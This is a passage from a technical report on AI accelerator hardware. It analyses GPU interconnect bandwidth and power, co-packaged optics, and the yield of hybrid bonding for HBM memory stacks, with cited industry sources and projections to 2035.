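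Rubin gained bandwidth differently, by sending data in both directions at once over each pair of wires. Earlier GPUs used each pair in only one direction. Each Rubin receiver subtracts a copy of its own chip's signal to recover the other's. The copy has to line up to within a fraction of a symbol, and a symbol lasts less than ten picoseconds. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that NVIDIA would otherwise have needed about ten thousand cables per rack instead of five thousand, and that the existing cables already cause failures. A pair has only two directions, so this doubling can't be repeated. Rubin's bandwidth also fell short of the 3.6 TB/s that NVIDIA first specified.

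Madhavan and colleagues at the optical-chip company Lightmatter say that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 2,358-fold in ten years, while link bandwidth rose only 22-fold. The 2,358-fold figure matches Rubin's 50 PF of compressed 4-bit arithmetic divided by the 16-bit speed of the faster version of the P100. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the gain is about 190-fold, so arithmetic speed has outgrown link bandwidth by a factor of about ten rather than 100.

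### The work on 448 Gb/s

Sending 448 Gb/s one way with PAM4 requires frequencies up to 112 GHz. Gazettabyte, an optical communications news site, quotes OIF president Nathan Tracy saying that test channels have improved from 75–80 GHz in October 2024 to nearly 100 GHz. OIF vice president Cathy Liu puts the practical limit at about 90 GHz, largely because of connectors. Using more voltage levels would lower the required frequency but leave less room for noise.

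| Scheme | Bits per symbol | Highest frequency at 448 Gb/s | Noise penalty against PAM4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM4 | 2 | 112 GHz | none |
| PAM6 | about 2.5 | 90 GHz | 3.6 dB |
| PAM8 | 3 | 75 GHz | 6.1 dB |

Synopsys engineers measured this trade-off at about half the speed for an Ethernet Alliance panel (2025). The same channel lost 22 dB at the frequency PAM4 needed and 17 dB at the frequency PAM6 needed. PAM6 gained 5 dB from the lower loss and gave up 3.6 dB, for a net gain of 1.4 dB. Some of that gain is unusable because unevenly spaced voltage levels hurt PAM6 more. PAM6 also needs more circuitry, with 36 comparators instead of 16 in one type of equaliser, according to SemiWiki.

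The OIF started work on its first two 448 Gb/s specifications in February 2026, one for links from a chip to an optical module and one for long copper links. By mid-March it hadn't chosen the number of signal levels or a reach for the copper version. Tracy thinks at least a metre may be possible. The OIF's long-reach project for 112 Gb/s took four years, and at that pace the new one would finish around 2030, although demand from AI companies may speed it up.

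Even then, a one-way 448 Gb/s lane would carry no more per pair of wires than Rubin's pairs were designed to carry. A gain would require 448 Gb/s in both directions at once, with half as much time per symbol for the subtraction. The next step, to 896 Gb/s, looks harder. In the OIF's presentation, a Keysight engineer estimates that it will come in 2028 and run at about 170 GHz, but the same presentation shows today's electrical channels ending at 120 GHz.

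### Rubin's links in watts

Finn takes 4 picojoules per bit, Marvell's figure for its 224 Gb/s SerDes, as the energy cost of NVIDIA's links. Rubin's 3 TB/s is 24 trillion bits per second, so:

24 × 10¹² bits per second × 4 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit = 96 watts

That is 4% to 5% of the 1,800 to 2,300 watts that Chu and colleagues give for the whole GPU.

The 96 watts probably covers both ends of the link. Marvell says that saving one picojoule per bit can cut a system's power by up to 100 watts. For a switch with 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s, that figure is right only if the 4 picojoules per bit cover a lane's transmitter and receiver together. Rubin's 12 trillion bits per second each way would then use 48 watts on the GPU and another 48 in the switch.

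Conventional optics would use several times as much power. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, put an 800 Gb/s optical module at 16 to 17 watts. Carrying Rubin's traffic would take 15 modules at the GPU's end, which would draw about 250 watts on top of the SerDes that feed them. The switch's end would need the same again. Designers therefore use copper for every link short enough to allow it.

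### Moving the optics into the package

A conventional optical module plugs into the front of a server, 15 to 30 centimetres from the chip. The electrical signal degrades on the way, so the module contains a signal processor to clean it up before a modulator converts it to light. That processor uses about half of the module's power.

Co-packaged optics moves the conversion onto the processor's package, which shortens the electrical path to tens of millimetres or less and makes the signal processor unnecessary. Patel and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA's co-packaged switches use 4 to 5 watts per 800 Gb/s, including the lasers, about 73% less than a module. Meta measured a 65% saving on a Broadcom switch. For Rubin's traffic, that would be 60 to 75 watts at the GPU's end, plus a short electrical link.

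Optical links replace only the cable and the longest wires. Data still travels electrically inside the dies and from the compute die to the optical engine, and switch chips still process it electrically, so within a rack the power saving over copper is small or negative. The main gains are longer reach and room to add bandwidth, since one fibre can carry many wavelengths. Lightmatter's example design puts 16 wavelengths of 112 Gb/s on each fibre and gives an accelerator 112 Tb/s, or 14 TB/s, from two optical engines. The lasers usually sit outside the package because they fail more often than the other parts.

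TrendForce's *Silicon Photonics Race Intensifies as TSMC Targets 2026 COUPE Production* (2026) describes TSMC's version, COUPE, which stacks an electrical die directly on a photonic die. It reports that the joint between the dies loses 0.06 dB at 112 Gb/s, or about 1% of the power, compared with 1.38 dB, or about 27%, for microbumps.

According to TrendForce, TSMC said that its 200 Gb/s ring modulator entered production in 2026, with four times the energy efficiency of copper links and a tenth of the delay. The modulator is a tiny loop that removes light of one wavelength from a passing beam, and a voltage switches this effect on and off. "Production" may overstate its progress, since Bits&Chips describes only limited trial production so far and expects full adoption to take many years.

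Reliability data are also limited. In Meta's tests, co-packaged optics averaged 2.6 million device-hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for pluggable modules. But Patel and colleagues note that the tests covered only 15 switches for about 11 months, and that a failure in a package can disable 64 ports at once.

### Heat and assembly yield

Light-guiding parts change their behaviour with temperature, so heat from a nearby processor can affect them. Ahmad and colleagues report Marvell's comparison of three positions for an optical engine beside a processor at full power. The photonic die warmed by less than 5 °C on the organic substrate, about 20 °C over a silicon bridge and about 25 °C on a silicon interposer. The interposer position also heated up about twelve times as fast when the processor's load changed.

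Ring modulators need heaters and feedback circuits to stay on their wavelength, and Marvell argues that these react too slowly. Marvell's engine uses a different modulator, which it can correct by adjusting a voltage. Ahmad and colleagues accept the thermal advantage but expect that modulator to be difficult to manufacture at scale. Marvell's test chip carried 224 Gb/s each way, about 2% of Rubin's link bandwidth.

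Optics stay cooler on the organic substrate, but they get less bandwidth. Connections there sit about 130 micrometres apart and, according to the OIF's presentation, carry about 2 terabits per second per millimetre of die edge. Finer connections on an interposer or bridge carry more than 10. A designer who wants five times the bandwidth from the same edge must therefore put the optics on an interposer or bridge, where they get hottest.

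A photonic interposer puts the light paths underneath the processor, so data no longer has to leave through the die's edge. In a 2026 test, Lightmatter placed 15 dies on its M1000 interposer, which reached about 100 °C with 680 watts of heaters on top and coolant at 25 °C. Lightmatter's assembly yield of over 95% covers the electrical joints but not the optical parts. Marvell embeds small photonic dies only where a package needs them, partly because it expects poor yields from an interposer several reticles in size.

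### When links are the limit

Extending the roofline rule to links adds a third ceiling, equal to link bandwidth divided by the bytes sent per operation. One example is the 840-billion-weight model at 8 bits, split across a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Each token uses 42 billion of the weights, so it needs 84 billion operations.

Assume 60 layers, eight experts per token in each, and 7,168 numbers to describe a token, the top of the range that Madhavan and colleagues give for current models. If every expert sits on another GPU and the numbers travel at 16 bits, each token sends 60 × 8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 6.9 MB, and the results take up as much on the way back. For a prompt batch of 65,536 tokens, each GPU then needs:

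- 0.6 milliseconds to read its share of the weights from memory
- 4.4 milliseconds for the arithmetic
- 8.3 milliseconds to send its data at 1.5 TB/s, the link's speed in one direction.

The links take almost twice as long as the next slowest part, so doubling the memory bandwidth would not increase speed. Training also processes whole texts at once, so the links limit its speed too when operators split a model this way.

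Text generation is different because each new token requires reading the key-value cache. If that read is 1.3 GB, as in the earlier example of a 4,000-token text, it takes 68 microseconds of one GPU's memory time, while sending the token's data takes 9 microseconds. The links would become the bottleneck only if cache reads fell below about 180 MB per token.

Madhavan and colleagues simulated prompt processing for this model at 4 bits on GB300-class GPUs. They kept the arithmetic and memory the same, quadrupled the link bandwidth and extended the fast links from 72 GPUs to 1,152. Processing time fell by a factor of 2.2 for 8,000-token prompts and 2.9 for 128,000-token prompts. For a faster future GPU, the gain at 128,000 tokens was 5.7. Quadrupling the bandwidth can't by itself give more than a factor of four, so some of that gain came from no longer sending data over the slower network between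 racks. Lightmatter sells the optical links in the simulation, but the factor of 2.2 is plausible because, in the simple calculation above, sending takes 2.5 times as long as arithmetic on the same GPU.

### Link bandwidth per package in 2035

According to Finn, NVIDIA plans to link 1,152 GPUs of its 2028 Feynman generation across eight racks, with optical links between the racks. The estimates below are this report's own and use the same three packages as before, with 5, 12 and 24 compute dies. The power column covers the package's end of the links, including any lasers.

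| Case | Link bandwidth (TB/s) | Relative to Rubin | Growth per year | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 4× | 17% | 0.2 |
| Central | 30 | 10× | 29% | 0.6–0.8 |
| High | 75 | 25× | 43% | 1.5–1.9 |

In the low case, optics prove too fragile beside a hot processor, and packages keep using copper. Reaching 12 TB/s would take about 107 wire pairs in each direction at 448 Gb/s per pair, about 50% more pairs than Rubin has. That is feasible if each rack holds fewer, larger packages.

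The central case needs four or five optical engines like those in Lightmatter's design. Twelve dies in two rows of six leave four short edges free, with a total length of 104 millimetres. The links would have to carry about 2.3 terabits per second per millimetre of edge, slightly more than substrate connections can carry, so at least some of the engines would need the denser and hotter position. In the high case, designers have solved the heating problem and use dense connections throughout.

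Extending the 34% trend since 2016 would give about 42 TB/s. The central estimate is lower because lane speed rose tenfold over that period, and another tenfold rise would mean 2,000 Gb/s per lane. More wavelengths and fibres can replace some of that growth, but they add optical parts that manufacturers have barely begun to produce in volume.

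## Calculating the yield of hybrid bonding

Links between packages carry data that one package can't hold. A package could hold more data with taller memory stacks, and read it faster if the DRAM sat directly on the compute die. Both changes probably need hybrid bonding, and its yield determines how many layers a manufacturer can afford to stack.

Memory makers want hybrid bonding mainly because it makes stacks shorter. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which Jaesik Lee of SK hynix said that a memory stack can be at most 775 micrometres tall. Logic wafers have the same thickness, so a taller stack would stick out above the processor beside it. SK hynix has already thinned the dies in its 16-high stacks to about 50 micrometres or less and halved the gaps between them. Hybrid bonding eliminates the gaps. It also improves cooling. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung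 measured about 19% less thermal resistance in a hybrid-bonded stack than in a soldered one.

### From polishing to annealing

Each surface has copper pads set in an insulator, usually silicon dioxide or silicon carbonitride. The pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring pads. Factories already bond logic dies this way at pitches of 6 to 9 micrometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026).

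Manufacturers first polish both surfaces until their height varies by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Polishing leaves each copper pad a few nanometres lower than the insulator around it. Engineers want this recess because it leaves room for the copper to expand more than the insulator when heated. A pad 1.5 micrometres deep would grow about 8 nanometres taller between room temperature and 350 °C if it could expand freely, and it grows somewhat more because the insulator stops it from expanding sideways.

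If the recess is too deep, the two pads never meet and the connection stays open. If it is too shallow, the expanding copper pushes the insulators apart and the bond can peel. Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Hybrid Bonding Better* explains that polishing away too much insulator also exposes the metal barrier around each pad, which prevents bonding. The equipment maker Besi aims for a recess of 5 nanometres or less across the entire wafer.

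Next, sound waves in a cleaning liquid shake debris off the surfaces, and a nitrogen plasma activates the insulator by creating reactive sites that help it stick. The activated surface degrades if left too long, because moisture weakens the bond and corrodes the copper. In a test described by Chip Scale Review (2023), a 36-hour delay cut the yield from 98% to 80%. Cutting wafers into dies also makes dust. Chip Scale Review (2024) reports Micron's finding that laser dicing raised the number of particles sevenfold, far above what hybrid bonding allows. Plasma dicing leaves less debris than a laser or a saw.

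The bonding tool then lines up the two surfaces, using infrared light that passes through silicon, and brings them together at room temperature. The insulators stick on contact, and when two whole wafers meet, the bond spreads from the centre to the edge. Poor alignment raises resistance by shrinking the area where the pads touch, and can cause a short circuit by bringing each pad closer to its neighbour. A particle between the surfaces holds them apart.

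Annealing, the last step, heats the stack to about 350 °C. This strengthens the weak bonds between the insulators and makes the copper pads expand, meet and fuse. Memory tolerates heat poorly, and Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, blames delays in HBM partly on this step and partly on uneven copper recess. A cooler anneal needs a shallower and more even recess, because at 200 °C the same 1.5-micrometre pad would grow only about 5 nanometres. Copper with specially engineered grains fuses at about 200 °C, but the pads must still expand enough to meet.

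### Why a small particle opens a large void

A silicon wafer is stiff and can't bend sharply around a speck of dust. It bends gently, and the gap closes only where the attraction between the surfaces is strong enough to pull them together. For two identical wafers, a standard formula gives the radius of the void:

R = (2Et³ ÷ 3γ)^(1/4) × √h

Here E is the stiffness of silicon, t is the thickness of each wafer, γ is the energy released per unit area when the surfaces bond, and h is the height of the particle. Because the width of the void scales with the square root of h, a particle a hundredth as tall still opens a void a tenth as wide.

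*Void Formation Mechanism Related to Particles During Wafer-to-Wafer Direct Bonding* (Nagano, Iacovo and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments at the Belgian research centre imec in which artificial particles 25 micrometres wide were placed on a wafer before bonding. Some were tungsten, 2.0 micrometres thick, and others were a softer polymer, 2.6 micrometres thick. The tungsten particles opened voids about 750 micrometres across. The polymer particles, which the wafers compressed to 1.6 micrometres, opened voids about 650 micrometres across.

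The formula predicts a void 13.4 millimetres across for the polymer particles, 20 times the measured width. Nagano and colleagues suspect the formula leaves out airflow between the wafers and details of the bonding procedure. If the square-root rule holds anyway, a particle of either material 1 micrometre thick would create a void about 500 micrometres across. Such a void would cover about 2,000 pads at a 10-micrometre pitch and about 200,000 at a 1-micrometre pitch.

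Annealing for two hours at 250 °C made the bond six times as strong but left the voids the same size. Particles between whole wafers also leave a trail of smaller voids, because the bonding front splits around the particle and pushes trapped air outwards. These trails get longer towards the wafer's edge and can reach several millimetres, so a particle on one die may ruin another.

### The YAP+ model

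Chen and Gupta (2025), in *YAP+*, combine these failures into a formula for the yield of one bonded pair of dies:

Y = Y(overlay) × Y(copper recess) × Y(particles)

Each factor is the share of bonds that survive one type of failure, and multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent.

Overlay is the alignment of the top pads with the bottom ones. A pad at position (x, y) is off target by these amounts in the two directions:

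- x error = T_x − αy + Ex
- y error = T_y + αx + Ey

T is a shift of the whole surface, α is a small rotation, and E is a stretch caused mainly by warping. The model adds a random error for each pad. In the baseline case, a pad works if at least half of its area makes contact and at least half of the normal gap to its neighbour remains. A die works only if its most misaligned pad does, and that pad is usually far from the centre.

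For a 1-micrometre pitch, Chen and Gupta use pads 0.5 micrometres wide on one surface and 0.3 on the other. By their criteria, these pads can be misaligned by about 230 nanometres. The tolerance shrinks with the pads, to about 70 nanometres at a pitch of 0.3 micrometres. At the 10-micrometre pitch of today's HBM, it would be more than 2 micrometres. Current bonding tools can align surfaces to within about 50 nanometres, so alignment should be easy for HBM.

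The copper-recess factor depends on the combined height of each pair of facing pads. If p is the chance that this height falls within the safe range, and the die has N pads that must all work, then:

Y(copper recess) = p^N

The main inputs to the yield calculation are the average recess of the copper pads, how much it varies, the annealing temperature, the roughness of the insulator and the share of the surface that copper covers. A 100-square-millimetre die has 100 million pads at a 1-micrometre pitch, so for a 99% yield each pad's chance of failing can be no more than one in ten billion.

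The particle factor is the Poisson formula used earlier for single dies, with a "critical area" in place of the die area. The critical area is the region where a particle would cause a fatal void, and it extends beyond the die's edge because voids are wide. The main inputs are the number of particles per square centimetre, their thickness and the size of the die. The baseline is 0.1 particles per square centimetre, each at least 0.1 micrometres thick. Even a particle of the minimum thickness would open a void about 145 micrometres wide.

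### Die size, pitch and cleanliness

Chen and Gupta calculated the yield for three die sizes, two pitches and two particle densities, assuming that every pad must work. The table shows the yield counting only losses from particles, calculated from their equations and baseline inputs. Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins two whole wafers and then cuts them, while die-to-wafer bonding places single dies on a wafer.

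| Die size | Particles per cm² | Wafer-to-wafer | Die-to-wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm² | 0.1 | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| 50 mm² | 0.1 | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| 100 mm² | 0.1 | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 10 mm² | 0.01 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 50 mm² | 0.01 | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| 100 mm² | 0.01 | 98.7% | 99.0% |

At a 1-micrometre pitch, particles are an important cause of failure, so a tenfold cleaner process removes most of the loss at every die size.

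Shrinking the pitch to 0.3 micrometres barely changes the particle yield, since the voids were already much wider than the pitch. The other two factors get worse, because the alignment tolerance falls by 70% and each die has 11 times as many pads. If copper recess reduced yield by 1% at the wider pitch, it would reduce it by about 11% at the narrower one.

Larger dies have lower yields, but a system assembled from them can have a slightly higher yield. Chen and Gupta compared systems with 1,000 square millimetres of silicon in which every die must bond successfully. Counting only particle defects, and with the dirtier process, all the dies would bond successfully 32% of the time in a system of a hundred 10-square-millimetre dies and 35% of the time in a system of ten 100-square-millimetre dies. The system of small dies does worse because it has more total edge, and voids can extend into a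 die from beyond its edge.

### Whole wafers or single dies

Wafer-to-wafer bonding is faster and achieves finer pitches than die-to-wafer bonding because the tool aligns the whole wafer once. It also tolerates stretching and rotation better, because these cause the most misalignment at the wafer's edge and leave dies near the centre almost unaffected. In die-to-wafer bonding, the tool aligns each die separately, and too large an error at a die's edge ruins the whole die. In Chen and Gupta's calculations, shrinking the pitch therefore lowers the yield of die-to-wafer bonding more.

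For tall memory stacks, leaving out bad dies matters more. If 90% of the dies on each DRAM wafer worked and a manufacturer stacked 16 wafers without sorting, only 19% of the stacks would contain 16 good dies, even if every bond were perfect. Die-to-wafer bonding avoids this because the manufacturer tests the dies first.

The drawback is lower speed. Tom's Hardware reports that current die-to-wafer machines place about 1,600 to 2,000 dies an hour. The central case for 2035 has 24 stacks per package, which would require 384 placements if each stack had 16 dies. One machine could therefore supply four or five packages an hour, assuming no failures.

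### Which spare connections help

A spare pad only helps if it doesn't fail along with the pad it replaces. Spares don't help much with misalignment, which usually affects a pad and its neighbours together, but they work very well for copper recess. If one pad in a million fails at random and a die has a million essential pads, only 37% of dies survive. With one spare for each pad, nearly all dies survive, because both pads in a pair would have to fail.

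How well a spare pad protects against particles depends on its distance from the pad it replaces. Chen and Gupta found that in wafer-to-wafer bonding, spares helped substantially only when they were more than about 400 micrometres away, because a trail of voids can be long. In die-to-wafer bonding, 200 micrometres is generally enough. Sharing one spare among 20 pads did not improve particle yield, because pads in the same group sit close together and tend to fail together. Bhoumik, Chen and colleagues note in *DART* that faults in clusters or lines can also develop while a chip is in use. Distant spares need longer wires, which add delay.

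Yield also depends on where the essential pads are. A die has many dummy pads, which keep the polishing even, and so many duplicate power pads that losing a few does no harm. Chen and Gupta compared layouts in which only 20% of the pads were essential and had no spare. Grouping those pads in the middle of the die instead of around the edge raised the particle yield by more than 3 percentage points when whole wafers were bonded, but by less than 0.6 points when single dies were bonded. HBM's signal connections are similarly grouped in a central strip, so a calculation that treats every pad as essential probably underestimates its yield.

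### How far to trust the model

Chen and Gupta checked YAP+ against a simulator they wrote, using 300 sets of inputs, and the results matched closely. This is good evidence that the equations are a fast and accurate shortcut for the simulation. But the simulator uses the same failure criteria and void-size rules as YAP+, and Chen and Gupta don't compare the model with production data, so the match is no evidence that a factory would get those yields.

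The rules for void size come from the imec experiment, which used full-thickness wafers and no copper pads. DRAM dies for tall stacks are about a fifteenth as thick, so they bend more easily. The formula above, adapted for two different thicknesses, predicts voids about a seventh as wide when a 50-micrometre die is bonded to a full-thickness wafer. If that is right, the baseline particles would usually open voids about 25 micrometres wide, which is enough to destroy a few pads at HBM's pitch. The yield without spares would hardly change, but spares could sit much closer than 200 micrometres.

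Thin dies also cause a problem that YAP+ models only roughly. An and Zhao (2026) write in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* that thinner dies warp more and that taller stacks increase the risk of misalignment and bonding defects. Both work for Applied Materials, which sells equipment to fix this, but their claims are mechanically plausible.

### Laboratory results in 2026

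The best measured yield at a very fine pitch comes from Applied Materials and the Austrian equipment maker EV Group. Ahmad and colleagues report bonding whole wafers at a 450-nanometre pitch with 98% yield on a chain of 20 million links. If 98% of such chains had no break, about one link in a billion failed.

The yield this implies for a memory die depends on why the links failed. At this pitch, 20 million links cover about 4 square millimetres, while a die the size of Samsung's HBM4 base die covers 141. If particles caused the failures and the number of failures scaled with area, the larger die would have a yield of about 50%. If each link failed independently, a memory die with 1.4 million pads at a 10-micrometre pitch would have a yield of 99.9%. The broken links had residue from benzotriazole, a chemical that protects copper from corrosion, so the cause was at least partly chemical. A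 different metal barrier around the pads improved the yield considerably.

YAP+'s equations predict that particles at the baseline density would ruin about 1% of chains this size. The measured loss was 2%, so the prediction is about right for this test, though the residue shows the real process can fail in ways the model leaves out.

Intel got much worse results at lower temperatures, using fine-grained copper annealed at 175 and 200 °C, which is cool enough for memory. In two of three samples, about 60% of the connections tested worked. Intel calls this a lower bound because the test structures and probes had limitations. It also bonded whole wafers, although the technique is meant for single dies. If each die bonded with a 60% yield, only about one 16-high stack in 3,500 would work.

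Other results show that bonding at low temperature can still give high yield. The French research institute CEA-Leti achieved a yield of more than 97% after annealing at only 100 °C and without the plasma step. Several groups replaced the hard insulator with a polymer, which is soft enough to deform around particles. Mitsui Chemicals and the packaging company ASE bonded such a surface at 200 °C and a 10-micrometre pitch, the pitch HBM needs. Ahmad and colleagues expect yields to improve from 2027 as suppliers refine their materials and equipment.

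### The yield of a whole stack

A 16-high stack has 16 bonds, counting the one to the base die. If every bond has the same yield y and failures are independent, the yield of a stack with n bonds is y^n. At 99% per bond, this gives the 85% mentioned earlier. The table shows the yield per bond required for a given stack yield.

| Stack yield | Required per bond, 16 bonds | Required per bond, 20 bonds |
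|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| 85% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Yoon Chang-min, a professor at Inha University in South Korea, told 아시아경제's *[칩톡]"차세대 HBM 게임 체인저"…K-패키징 강호들 '하이브리드 본딩'에 소매 걷었다* (2026) that chips generally need a yield of at least 60% to break even. Raising the yield from 60% to 95% means cutting the failure rate per bond from about 3% to 0.3%.

For a memory die of 141 square millimetres on which every pad is essential, YAP+'s equations give a yield of 86% per bond and 10% for a 16-high stack at the baseline density of 0.1 particles per square centimetre. (아시아경제 quotes an industry source who puts current chip-to-wafer yields at about 10%, but it doesn't give the number of layers, so the match may be chance.) Cutting the density to a tenth raises the yields to 99% per bond and 79% per stack. A stack yield of 95% would take about 0.002 particles per square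 centimetre, or between one and two on a 300-millimetre wafer.

Because a failed stack takes its good dies with it, the number of DRAM dies a manufacturer must buy for each good stack is the number of layers divided by the yield:

- At 95%, a good 16-high stack uses 16.8 DRAM dies, so waste is small.
- At 85%, it uses 18.8.
- At 60%, it uses 26.7, and two base dies are lost for every three good stacks.

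At 99% yield per bond, 82% of 20-high stacks are good, and each good stack uses 24.5 dies on average, including those lost in failed stacks. This takes about 4% more DRAM per gigabyte than a 16-high stack with the same bond yield. At 96.9% per bond, it takes about 14% more. Buyers might accept either penalty for the extra capacity, but added height alone never makes a stack cheaper per gigabyte.

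Testing after each layer would save some dies, because the manufacturer could stop stacking once a bond failed. At 60% stack yield, this would reduce the number of dies used per good 16-high stack from 26.7 to about 21. But manufacturers can't test the bonds electrically until annealing has joined the copper, and the usual plan for HBM is to anneal after the last die is in place. Until then, they can use sound waves to look for voids.

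The calculation is too optimistic if warping makes each extra layer harder to bond, because yield then falls faster with height. Suppose the loss were 0.1% at the first bond, 0.2% at the second, and so on. A 16-high stack would then have a yield of 87% and a 20-high one 81%, whereas a constant loss that gave 87% at 16 layers would give 84% at 20. If failures cluster in a few stacks, the calculation is too pessimistic, because they ruin fewer stacks than the same number spread evenly.

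### Is there a physical ceiling?

At HBM's pitch, the low yields reported so far seem to result from an immature process. Most of the identified causes have known remedies, such as shorter waiting times, cleaner dicing and better barrier metals. There is no physical minimum to the number of particles. Logic manufacturers already sell hybrid-bonded chips in volume, although these have far fewer layers than an HBM stack.

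Silicon is stiff, so a tiny particle creates a wide void between the bonded surfaces. Copper expands only a limited amount when heated, so the annealing temperature has to suit the depth of the copper recess. These physical effects leave little room for error, but they don't fix the yield at a particular number. Losses compound over many bonds in any process, so each added layer requires better bonds to keep the same overall yield.

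Pitch is closer to a physical limit. In May 2026, imec and EV Group showed wafer-to-wafer bonding at a pitch of 200 nanometres, with pads less than 40 nanometres off target on every die. With pads in the same proportions as in YAP+, the tolerance at that pitch would be about 47 nanometres. At 100 nanometres it would be 23 nanometres, slightly tighter than the 25 nanometres that imec reached on 95% of dies in 2025 (van Gerven, 2026, *Imec and EVG push hybrid bonding to 200 nanometers*). But HBM's pitch is 50 times as wide as imec's, so this limit is unlikely to affect memory stacks before 2035.

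The figures below are new estimates of the yield that a leading memory maker could reach in 2035 with die-to-wafer bonding.

| Case | Yield per bond | 16-high stack | 20-high stack | DRAM dies per good 20-high stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 61% | 54% | 37 |
| Central | 99.5% | 92% | 90% | 22 |
| High | 99.8% | 97% | 96% | 21 |

The low case assumes 0.02 particles per square centimetre, a fifth of the model's baseline, with every pad essential. Stacks of 16 would barely break even by Yoon's rule and stacks of 20 would lose money, so manufacturers would probably keep using solder wherever it fits.

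The central case needs a particle density of 0.01 per square centimetre and a layout in which only about a third of the die's area is vulnerable. Both seem realistic by 2035, because that density is the cleaner of Chen and Gupta's two settings and HBM's signal pads already sit close together. The high case needs a process about two and a half times cleaner, or better use of spares.

When memory is bonded to the compute die, a bad bond can ruin the most expensive part of the package. The earlier example had five small stacks of four DRAM layers on each compute die. Building them in place would take 20 bonds, and the compute die would survive 90% of the time in the central case and 54% in the low case. If the manufacturer built and tested the stacks separately, only five bonds would put the compute die at risk, and its survival rate would rise to 98% in the central case and 86% in the low case.

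## Dating the move to hybrid bonding in memory and logic

Better yields make hybrid bonding possible, but memory makers will switch only when solder stops being good enough, because solder is cheaper. That could happen if a stack no longer fits under the height limit, needs connections closer together than solder allows, or runs too hot. So far, the height limit has come closest to forcing the switch.

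### The height of a stack

In a stack of n DRAM dies, all but the top one are thin "core" dies, and each of the n sits on a layer of solder bumps. The height is:

height = base die + top die + (n − 1) × core die + n × gap

Patel and colleagues explain that the top die has to be much thicker than the others to survive handling during later assembly. The calculation here assumes 60 micrometres for the base die and 100 for the top die.

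*The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* (Vardaman, 2025) reports that SK hynix shortened the connections in an 8-high stack by more than 100 micrometres, or at least 12.5 micrometres per layer, by removing the bumps. SK hynix has since halved the gap between layers to fit 16 of them, so about 7 micrometres is a fair estimate of the current gap. Sixteen such gaps add up to 112 micrometres, or 14% of a 775-micrometre stack, which agrees with Vardaman's figure that hybrid bonding makes a stack 10% to 15% thinner.

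The table shows how thick each core die can be under four height limits, in micrometres.

| Height limit | 16-high, solder | 16-high, hybrid | 20-high, solder | 20-high, hybrid | 24-high, solder | 24-high, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 30 | 37 | 22 | 29 | 17 | 24 |
| 775 | 34 | 41 | 25 | 32 | 19 | 27 |
| 900 | 42 | 49 | 32 | 39 | 25 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 56 | 37 | 44 | 29 | 37 |

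Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* gives the current range of die thickness as 30 to 50 micrometres. If 30 is the practical minimum, a soldered 16-high stack barely fits under the old height limit of 720 micrometres and fits with some margin under 775. A soldered 20-high stack doesn't fit under 775 because its dies would have to be 25 micrometres thick. With 30-micrometre dies, it would fit only if each gap shrank to about 2 micrometres. Hybrid bonding would allow 32-micrometre dies in a 20-high stack, about the same thickness as those in a soldered 16-high stack.

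The result doesn't depend much on the assumed base and top dies, since an error of 20 micrometres in their combined thickness changes the thickness of each core die by only about one micrometre. The core dies in SK hynix's 16-high HBM4 must be thinner than the roughly 50 micrometres reported in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026), because fifteen dies of that thickness would take up 750 of the 775 micrometres available and leave only 25 for everything else in the stack.

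### When the limit rose to 775 micrometres

Reports from the time show that JEDEC settled the higher limit before January 2026, the date Tom's Hardware gives in its overview of hybrid bonding. In March 2024, TechPowerUp's *JEDEC Agrees to Relax HBM4 Package Thickness* (2024) relayed a Korean report that JEDEC's members had agreed on 775 micrometres for both 12-high and 16-high HBM4. They had failed to agree in two earlier rounds of talks, according to TweakTown's *JEDEC chills on next-gen HBM4 thickness*.

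That agreement wasn't final. JEDEC left out the height when it previewed the standard in July 2024, and Asia Business Daily's *JEDEC "Next-Generation Standard Nearing Completion"* attributed the omission to disagreement among members. TrendForce's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Standard, Potentially Easing Pressure on Hybrid Bonding Adoption* (2025) reports that JEDEC published the standard in April 2025 with a nominal thickness of 775 micrometres for both stacks. April 2025 is therefore the right date for the new limit, which Patel and colleagues were already discussing that August, five months before the date in Tom's Hardware.

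The height limit for HBM stacks may rise again. In April 2026, TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) reported that JEDEC was considering about 900 micrometres from HBM4E onwards. By July, 900 to 1,000 micrometres was under discussion for later memory, including 20-high HBM5, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026). At 900 micrometres, solder would work for 20 layers but not for 24.

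In August 2026, Jaesik Lee of SK hynix was still treating 775 micrometres as the height limit for a memory stack, because a taller one would stick out above the processor beside it. Patel and colleagues note that current equipment can't handle thicker processor wafers. They suggest raising the processor on thicker material underneath, but this would lengthen the wires to memory and make silicon bridges harder to use.

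### Why HBM4 stayed on solder

Once 16 layers fitted without hybrid bonding, makers needed other reasons to pay for it. Semiconductor Engineering points out that a maker adopting it would have to compete on price with makers still using solder.

Testing is also harder with hybrid bonding. Pax Wang of the chipmaker UMC told Semiconductor Engineering that manufacturers can test memory layers before soldering them, but that touching a hybrid-bonding pad with a test probe can damage it or leave particles behind. UMC therefore polishes the surface again after testing.

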